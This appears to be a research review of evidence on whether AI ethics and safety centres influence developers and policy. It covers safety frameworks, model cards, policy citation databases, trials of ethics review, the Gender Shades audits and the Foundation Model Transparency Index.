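The law has started to give these documents some force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. So if a company wrote a centre's test into its framework, the test might become a legal obligation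 even if no legislator had discussed it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, and METR have also each published an analysis of what existing frameworks have in common. A company drafting its first framework could use such an analysis as a checklist. But a list of common elements describes what companies already do, so it reflects their practice at least as much as it influences it. Scoring exercises, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are similarly limited as evidence of influence, because they record what a company discloses but not where it got the idea.

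The most visible outside contribution to developers' documents is probably Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made with the company Scale AI. It consists of very hard academic questions from many disciplines, and developers, including Anthropic, report their scores on it when they announce new models. By a simple count of mentions, it would be one of the most successful things any safety centre has done.

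The benchmark that developers adopted, however, measures capability. A higher score means that a model knows more and reasons better, not that it is safer. The benchmark may still help with safety, since governments and the public need to know how fast AI is improving. But a safety centre whose best-known product is a target for capability has at most changed what developers measure and perhaps what they train for, and it isn't clear that these changes were in the direction it wanted.

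Developers had nearly reached the top scores on older academic tests and needed a harder one to show that their new models were better. Another group would probably have supplied it if the centre had not, perhaps with Scale AI's help.

### Model cards, datasheets and the EU AI Act

Model cards and datasheets are among the few products of responsible AI research named in the text of a law. A model card is a short report on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, and explains who collected the data, how and why. Septiandri and colleagues point out that the draft AI Act refers to both.

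A recital in the final Act, adopted in 2024, encourages developers of free and open-source tools to follow "widely adopted documentation practices", such as model cards and datasheets. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a European law but are not binding by themselves. This is real but mild recognition, since the recital addresses a limited group of developers and following it is voluntary. The phrase "widely adopted" also suggests that lawmakers were endorsing a practice that had already spread.

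The practice of documenting models and datasets came mostly from companies. Eight of the nine people who proposed model cards, at the conference now called FAccT, worked at Google. Four of the seven people who wrote the datasheets paper held posts at Microsoft's research division. One of the four, Kate Crawford, had also co-founded the AI Now Institute, an interdisciplinary centre at New York University, so the work had some link to a centre. But someone who sorted the papers by venue would credit an academic conference, and someone who sorted them by employer would mostly credit Google and Microsoft.

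The case is not unusual. Ahmed and colleagues found that half of the 50 most-cited papers from the leading responsible AI conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. Citation counts for the whole field therefore overstate what universities, let alone centres, have contributed. They can also understate the contribution of centres, because a company researcher may have trained at one or developed an idea with people there.

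Even without this research, the drafters of the AI Act would surely have required documentation, because European product law had long required manufacturers to keep technical files. The two papers probably influenced what the documents contain and what people call them.

A citation can affect wording more directly. Septiandri and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on AI drew on a 2018 article in a business technology journal for the definition of trust in its 2019 ethics guidelines. A definition can affect everything that follows from it, so one such reference may have more influence than a dozen in a bibliography, and a citation count would not show this.

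Most influence on legislation is harder to trace, because statutes have no bibliographies. The published text of the AI Act does not show whether Ada Lovelace Institute staff helped to shape it, as they claim. A researcher would have to compare successive drafts with the institute's submissions and look for changes that follow its wording. The same approach could work for the Alan Turing Institute's guidance on AI in the public sector, if its phrases turn up in later official documents. Shared wording is persuasive only when the phrase is unusual, so a common phrase such as "human oversight" would not be evidence of influence.

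### Research cited in policy documents

Policy reports sometimes have bibliographies. Overton, a database used in most of this research, collects documents from governments, think tanks, charities and international organisations. As the United Nations University (UNU) explains, it also matches the references in these documents to academic papers. A centre can enter its publications and see which reports have cited them.

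Overton has large gaps. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that only 7.7% of its documents contain references to scholarly work. Government documents are less likely to cite research than other organisations' documents, although most centres want to affect government decisions. Detection is also poor for some countries, such as Japan and China, where most of the documents come from local governments that may write in their own language and cite local literature. A centre whose report changed a ministry's decision will often find no sign of it in Overton.

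For a baseline, *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) matched the papers cited in Overton's documents with Scopus, a large index of academic publications. Policy documents had cited about 5% of the papers published from 1996 to 2019. A centre with 200 papers of typical age and subject could therefore expect policy documents to cite about ten of them even without promoting them, so ten cited papers in its annual report would be an average result.

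The 5% baseline may not be right for AI. *Overton* (2022), which describes the database, concluded that the documents in it cite academic work often enough to support evaluation in fields such as health, economics, social care and the environment. These examples do not include AI, which was then a young subject for policy.

Researchers have since begun to study AI policy specifically. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found a steep rise in AI policy documents from 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations. The research these documents cited came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. This is awkward for centres whose computer scientists publish at conferences and whose policy staff write reports. They could submit work to such journals, but these reject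 most submissions, and a regulator may need an answer before peer review is complete.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links to research articles. They sorted the paths from research to policy into four types, based on whether research reached a policy document directly or through another document, and whether something reinforced the effect. Indirect influence was important. Intergovernmental organisations often cited research in reports that other policymakers then used. Research from EU countries mainly supported policy in these organisations and the EU itself, while American research also supported policy abroad.

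If an international organisation cites a centre's paper on auditing algorithms, and three national governments then cite the organisation's report but not the paper, a direct count gives the centre one citation, though its work may have reached four documents. A European centre that wants to influence a particular government might therefore benefit from working with an international body first. But the evidence of influence gets weaker with each step, because the governments may have used a part of the report that had nothing to do with auditing.

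The high number of links is a reason to interpret them cautiously. They average more than 160 per document, though a few very long reports may account for many of them. A paper that is one of 160 references may have shaped a recommendation or only supported a passing remark in a footnote.

Fame distorts these counts as it does those for patents. Dorta-González (2025), in *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, examined nearly 150,000 articles on various policy topics and found that citations by other scholars were the best predictor of citations in policy documents. Mentions in the news and on blogs were also associated with more policy citations. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) found that a small group of scientists dominated the 230,737 papers that intergovernmental bodies had cited. Governments also mostly cite sources from the same part of the world.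 Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million documents for *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*.

A centre that hires a famous professor will see its policy citations rise, even if the professor's work has no more effect on policy than before. Biancani and colleagues faced this selection problem. A fairer test would pair each of a centre's papers with one from elsewhere on the same subject, from the same year and with a similar number of academic citations, and compare how often policy documents cite each. This might be too strict, since a centre may also increase a paper's academic citations, but it would at least stop centres from getting credit for fame their staff already had.

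Someone would then have to read the documents. Septiandri and colleagues considered using software to work out why each patent cited a paper, but gave up because they had no reliable examples to train it on and an existing method gave unpromising results. Language models have improved a lot since then and might now do the first sorting. For a single centre, though, one person could read all the citing passages in a few days and mark which support a recommendation, which supply a definition and which are decorative. They could then ask whoever wrote the first two kinds what they would have written without the cited paper.

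## Trials of ethics review inside research and development projects

Some researchers have given project teams ethics advice while the teams were still making decisions, and recorded what the teams changed. Some made the advice a condition of funding, some worked beside scientists for weeks, and some gave engineers something to read. Only the researchers who tested reading material assigned people to it at random, so the mildest measures have the most rigorous evidence.

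### Ethics review as a condition of funding

American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and research on an algorithm often has no human participants, so they do not review most AI research. Funders do little to fill this gap. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that the funding criteria of bodies such as the NSF and UK Research and Innovation mostly concern public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention possible harm.

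In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review. It began with grants from the university's AI centre, Stanford HAI, which releases the money only when applicants have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It names the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design will reduce them.
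2. The centre judges the proposals on their merits and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different field, and score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals, then either clears each project or asks the applicants to respond, for as many rounds as necessary.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the centre takes the final decision.

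In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for a response on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the readers raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Some of the resulting commitments concerned the design itself. The panel asked a team that wanted to build AI tutors whether schools might use them to replace teachers and whether the software might neglect pupils likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups. Another team wanted to measure stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. After several exchanges, these researchers promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published. This would inform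 readers about the protections, but would not stop a company from copying the technology without them.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. The journal version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. The 58% and the interval are both consistent with 15 of 26 respondents. If one person from each of the 12 projects with no respondents had answered no, the share would have been about 40%.

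The interviews were a stricter test because researchers had to say what had changed. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name something specific. One of them, an engineer on a project about buildings and well-being, said the team was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

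Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied for the grant because of the review. They used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, which should have made criticism easier, but any researchers who hoped for another grant still had a reason to speak well of the review. They did not compare these grants with similar ones that had skipped the review, and they did the evaluation too early to check whether the finished projects kept their promises.

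Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had since covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI also gave applicants a template with more specific questions, after early applicants had complained about starting from a blank page. In one project, researchers building software to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel voluntarily. In response, the panel developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI still asked applicants for a one-page statement in its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*.

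The review has survived and grown, which shows that researchers will tolerate such a process, but the 2024 account gives no new figures on how many designs changed. The account also came from people involved in the review, who submitted it to urge the NSF to adopt something similar.

The same group sees scale as the main problem. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) warn that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of academics' time and can slow down grants, and that a large scheme may become a checklist exercise. They also describe a stronger version at the European Research Council, where the commitments researchers make on ethically complex projects become part of the grant contract. The funder can then enforce those commitments after the money has gone out, when a review that only controls the release of funds has lost most of its influence.

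### Social scientists in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research took the opposite approach, giving its researchers continuous contact with laboratories but no power over them. Its founder, Erik Fisher of Arizona State University, had developed a set of questions during 33 months in a laboratory. His project then used NSF money to place social scientists and humanities researchers, mostly doctoral students, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and similar subjects. Fisher's final report to the NSF covers 30 such studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks.

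The visitor regularly met with a scientist to discuss a decision in that scientist's current work, rather than arriving with a list of ethical issues. They talked about the goal, the problems that had come up, what the scientist could do differently and whom the work might affect. The visitor told the group what they had observed, watched what happened next and asked again, but the scientists did not have to change anything.

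*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which reports a more recent use of the method, divides the expected effect into three stages. First, assumptions and values shape the work unnoticed. Then the researcher notices them, and finally may change something on purpose. Fisher and Guston (2012) give an example of the early stages in *STIR*. A laboratory director told one visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here". Later, a member of the same laboratory exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" after finishing an exercise with the questions.

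About two-thirds of the studies recorded practical changes. The visitors could choose how much to use the questions, which allowed a comparison. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Fisher's report.

| Use of the questions to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in research practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

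Such a clear pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it does not prove that the questions caused the changes. Suspicious scientists might have refused both to do the exercises and to change anything. The visitors also recorded the results themselves, and those who regularly asked scientists what they could do differently were more likely to notice when they did it. There was no comparison laboratory without a visitor, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

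The changes reported also varied widely. In an environmental engineering laboratory, a researcher first dismissed a conversation about waste as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous, but the group could not settle the question. After Daan Schuurbiers, who worked in Dutch and American laboratories, asked critical questions about safety during a presentation, several people began wearing lab coats again. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

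Other changes had little to do with ethics. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, an idea from an earlier conversation. Another laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. Fisher regards these gains as evidence that social reflection and scientific creativity support each other. They might also explain why scientists liked the visits. Counting only changes made for the sake of people outside the laboratory would lower the proportion.

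A year and a half after a visit, one laboratory director told Schuurbiers that some of the resulting changes had "stuck" and others had not, and suggested that the lasting ones were connected with a student's own research motives. This is one director's opinion, but it fits the accounts of company ethics staff, who did best when they could present a change as a product improvement.

### Ethics flags on finished papers

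Academic conferences intervene much later. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, can flag a paper for ethics review. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. The team found 446 that had later appeared in a new version and compared the relevant parts of the two versions by hand.

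In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by adding a safety evaluation, removing identifying details or restricting access to data. These changes may have had other causes. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and judged that in six of them the practice had existed before the flag.

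Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer in a group of three to five had raised the ethical concern, and a new group at the next conference might not raise it at all. Of 25 researchers invited to an interview, three agreed. None described the review as a reason to change the direction of their research, and one called it "really about an editorial process".

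The 17% figure probably understates how much flags can change projects. It leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have kept their promises, and projects that authors abandoned because of the criticism. But it is the only figure here for which outsiders compared earlier and later versions of so many projects.

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. They also propose a short ethics submission before the research is complete. The disclosure rule would require little effort and would prevent authors from escaping a criticism by changing conferences, but it would take effect after most of the work was done.

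### Codes, reminders and technical advice

Writing guidance is the easiest thing a centre can do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional software engineers to imagine that they had joined a company as lead developer, and to choose what they would do in 11 situations. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that the company's culture was based on the code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

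The code of ethics had no detectable effect on any of the 11 choices. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

This does not prove that codes are useless. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of that size, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points in a single situation. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the minds of one engineer in ten. Participants also only said what they would do, and they may be more or less cautious at work. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical choices when people saw a code, while others found no effect.

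The researchers did find one difference by accident. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, while other students were more likely to. Perhaps a memorable case works better than a list of principles, or students who follow such news already cared more. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal.

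Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, went further and measured what people built. About 400 machine-learning engineers, mostly from a university training course and the rest freelancers, wrote algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information on a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others a skewed sample, as real data often are. Some of those with the skewed sample also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others received the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct the problem. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real test results they knew.

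Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error, not bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most engineers did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

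This suggests that a centre may have more effect by supplying a well-made dataset than by explaining well why datasets matter. The engineers did not have to find the data, pay for it or persuade a manager to wait for it. A product team would have to, unless a centre had already prepared the data.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | When advice arrives | What happens if the team ignores it | Changes reported | Who judged |
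|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford review | Before the money | The grant may be delayed or refused | 58% of respondents said it influenced their design | The researchers themselves |
| Embedded social scientist | During the work | Nothing | About two-thirds of studies recorded practical changes | The embedded visitors |
| ICLR ethics flag | After the experiments | The paper may be rejected | 17% of resubmitted papers changed methods or procedures | Outsiders comparing versions |
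| Code of ethics | Just before a hypothetical choice | Nothing | No detectable effect | Researchers comparing random groups |

The percentages fall as the test gets stricter, which could account for much of the difference between them, so they are not a ranking. The best available figure for the Stanford review under something closer to the ICLR standard is 25%, from the four of 16 interviewees who could name a specific change. That is not much above 17% and is based on very few people.

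The evidence for early review is more consistent. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data could not use the panel's advice, and researchers whose papers were flagged had finished most of their experiments. Company ethics staff described the same difficulty with products close to launch.

The power to withhold money seems to matter mostly because it makes everyone take part. The Stanford panel refused nobody in its first year. Among those it asked to respond, 67% reported an influence, only slightly more than the 58% overall. One engineer said their team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. Writing for a well-informed reader may therefore account for much of the effect, but many teams would probably not write anything if their funding did not depend on it.

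A regular visitor can produce changes without having any power, at least in laboratories that have agreed to the visits, but placements take a lot of time. One person would have needed about 37 years to complete a 12-week placement for each of the 160 or so proposals that the Stanford panel has reviewed. A centre could reserve placements for the few projects that worry reviewers most, and the visitor could then see whether a team kept the promises it made to get its grant. None of these studies tested this combination of review and placements.

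### University projects and companies in a race

Most of the people in these trials worked or studied at universities, and many had chosen to take part. A company about to release a product has more to lose from a delay, and its rivals may not wait.

The Stanford review partly answers the objection, because applicants could not get the money without going through it. Companies also control resources that teams need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest attaching a similar review to decisions about interns and permanent staff. A company could do the same with computing power.

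Some of the evidence comes from outside universities, since the experiments on codes and reminders included working engineers and some of Fisher's colleagues have worked in private laboratories. But the professional engineers responded no better to a code than students did, so there is little reason to hope written material will work in companies when it has failed elsewhere.

An engineer on a product team usually cannot rewrite a research question the way a professor can. Product schedules can also be short. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a 12-week placement that began with the first model would have run past the planned launch of the second. The same review would probably change fewer things in a company like this than in a university, except where a change also improved the product or removed a legal risk.

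Recent work with companies has shifted towards the stage when teams choose what to build. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), 15 professionals with at least two years' experience of AI innovation rated and sorted six early ideas for educational products, including an AI career adviser and a story generator for schoolchildren. The recruitment material mentioned finding ideas with high benefit and low risk but did not mention ethics, so it was less likely to attract only people who already cared about it. However, the researchers supplied the ideas, so nobody had to give up a product their company wanted. The workshop in *Engaged AI Governance* involved a real company, but an unusually willing one.

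A company could run a better test by randomly choosing which new projects get an ethics review at the start, and asking outsiders to compare the first plans with the released products. If 17% of projects would make a relevant change without the review, the company would need about 100 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling to 34%. A large developer could find that many if it included small features and internal tools, but a centre working with a single start-up would have to combine its results with those of other centres.

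## Before-and-after studies of companies scored or tested from outside

Without a company's permission, a centre can test a product that anyone can buy, publish the result with the company's name, and test again a year later. It can do the same with the documents companies publish. This avoids the main weakness of interviews, which is that they rely on people remembering why a decision was made, but the cause of any change remains uncertain.

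AI products tend to improve whether or not anyone criticises them, so a better result on a second test proves little by itself. The stronger studies also measure companies that the first report did not name. Suppose a named company's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, while an unnamed rival's falls from 30% to 22%. If both would otherwise have improved at the same pace, eight points of the named company's improvement would have come anyway, and the publicity may explain the other 12. That estimate is too low if the rival read the report and started fixing its own product in response.

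### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known example concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Buolamwini worked at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which is interdisciplinary but not devoted to ethics.

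In two existing sets of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so software could do well on those sets while often failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the maker before they tell the public. They sent the three companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

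*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018. It added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's error rates for the groups on which it did worst and best.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
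|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | 8.7% |

The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, which leaves two cells empty and makes the subtraction in the example above impossible. In 2018 both had overall error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which ranged from 6.2% to 12.1%. Perhaps their error rates had stayed the same because nobody had publicized them, or perhaps the rates had started higher and fallen just as fast.

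Five companies is also a very small sample. If the researchers had chosen the three named companies at random, all three would have come out ahead of the other two by chance one time in ten. But they chose them partly for their market share, and market leaders may have more money for improvements. Kairos, one of the other two, was an imperfect comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. Buolamwini was also testing the effect of her own work, although anyone with the photographs could have checked the error rates.

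IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and testing. These statements come closer to giving a reason for the decision than a citation in a patent does, though a company under criticism has an obvious motive to say that it listened.

Nine weeks is a short time for IBM to have collected new photographs, retrained a model and released it, so the company may already have been working on a new version. If so, the audit would have affected the release date, or the attention IBM paid to darker-skinned women, more than the decision to update. Megvii raises a different doubt about the audit's influence, because it said the least about the audit, at least in English, yet its gap shrank the most.

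Despite these doubts, the audit probably changed the products or made the changes happen sooner. Three companies closed much of a specific gap within months of learning about it, and two of them mentioned the research. This is stronger evidence of influence on a product than any patent count or interview study.

### What the companies left alone

A test of one task shows little about the rest of a product. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin (*Saving Face*, 2020). Earlier audits had publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai, for errors in guessing sex. The team also tested whether the software could guess a person's age to within eight years, which those audits had not covered.

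| Company | Earlier public audit of sex classification | Gap in guessing sex | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Amazon's result adds a case that the retest lacked, a company that was unnamed in one round and named in the next. Its gap in guessing sex was 31.4 points in August 2018, before anyone had named it for that task, and half a point 14 months later, so it followed the same course as Microsoft. The two tests used different photographs, and the celebrities in the second might be easier to classify. But Clarifai had a gap of 19 points on the same celebrities, so they were not easy for every company's system.

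The age results suggest that companies fix the task that outsiders test and leave the others unfixed. Raji and colleagues are rightly cautious about this, because no one had measured the age gap before and Microsoft and Amazon may have narrowed it too. Clarifai's smaller gap means little, since it guessed age correctly only 55% of the time. Four of the six researchers also worked at Google, a competitor of Microsoft and Amazon.

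The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Better guesses about customers' sex would not have helped a bank that uses face recognition to check their identities.

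A company can also improve its score without improving its product as much. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. The software might have been safe to use if it had given no answer in the other cases, but a customer who accepted its best guess every time would have had the higher error rate.

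IBM's attempt to make its software fairer caused harm of its own. The company built a large set of varied faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but the people pictured had not agreed to help train face recognition. Raji and colleagues also question whether anyone should want better software for guessing sex, since it misdescribes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended. When an audit reports an error rate, the company may try to lower it without considering whether to sell the product at all.

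Civil rights groups, shareholders and politicians cited the audit in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law existed. These decisions had a far greater effect than the new software versions on people whom police might misidentify. The timing suggests that the protests triggered the decisions and that the audit contributed by giving campaigners a number to quote.

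### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders cannot test what a company keeps to itself, such as the data it used to train a model, and can only record whether the company discloses it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's founders came from two Stanford institutes, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, so it is a product of interdisciplinary centres.

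Each company can earn up to 100 points, one for each indicator. The indicators cover how the company builds a model (such as its training data and energy use), the model itself (its abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release (who uses it, and how the company handles misuse). Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then object before publication.

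The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The researchers changed the method, the questions and the list of companies over that period, so the rise and fall may not reflect real changes in how open the companies were.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did so. These 14 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the companies released the information in reports the researchers had requested. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that some companies set up internal procedures to prepare these reports. But some of the information took little effort to provide. For example, several companies gained points by explaining that they had not used human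 labour to create training data.

The gains were also uneven. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 50 points, while OpenAI rose by one.

In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A company's score could therefore have fallen in 2025 because the test was harder.

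The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 give a fairer comparison. Some of the figures below are derived from the changes Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
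| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55 | 49 |

These nine fell by about six points on average, to 49, and the rest of the 17-point fall came from the change of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024. Among the nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16, while the other seven fell by about 15 on average. Harder questions can explain some of that fall, but IBM still earned the highest score in the index's history.

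Companies did stop disclosing a few details on questions that had stayed the same. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta had published a technical report on an earlier model, Llama 2, but not on Llama 4. Mistral, a French developer, fell partly because it had changed its main model from one that anyone could download to one that it kept private, a decision the index had not prevented.

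The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to compile the reports on Anthropic, Mistral and four others themselves. These reports scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, mainly because a company can reveal what outsiders cannot find. Less open companies may also be less willing to write a report. The index can get new information only from companies that take part, and a company that dislikes its score can stop doing so.

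### Why large developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

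This is plausible, but the same scores could arise without anyone paying attention to the ranking. The large developers share the same reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and rivals could learn from figures on computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, which looks more like the result of similar pressures than of aiming for a similar total. Meta's answers differed more from the others', but its score had fallen by 29 points in a year, which doesn't suggest it was protecting its place in the middle.

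Customer demand may explain the highest scores better than the index's influence does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, and may ask how it was made. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for this reason. But almost every disclosure in IBM's report copies the layout of the researchers' examples, so the index clearly shaped how IBM presented the information. IBM may have disclosed the information to satisfy its customers and used the index as a guide to the format, much as a company might adopt a centre's fairness test because of a regulator.

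### Effects on law, and on products

Wan and colleagues say that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and into a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. If so, the index may influence law for longer than it influences any company's score. But the team is describing its own success. As with the Ada Lovelace Institute's similar claim, somebody would have to compare drafts of the AI Act to check it, here from before and after October 2023.

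Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was among the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and he may have carried ideas from the index into the code. The researchers also designed some of the 2025 indicators to match the EU's template for describing training data, and they expect scores on training data to rise as the law takes effect. Such a rise would be evidence of the law's influence, and only indirectly of the index's.

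The Act's penalties took effect for these developers in August 2026. The latest edition listed on the index's website is from December 2025, so it cannot show whether the expected rise has happened.

Companies earn most points on the index for describing what they do. A company that reports a poor result on a risk test earns the same point as one that reports a good result. IBM's 95 therefore does not mean that its models are safer than Anthropic's, and a developer could gain 30 points without changing its models.

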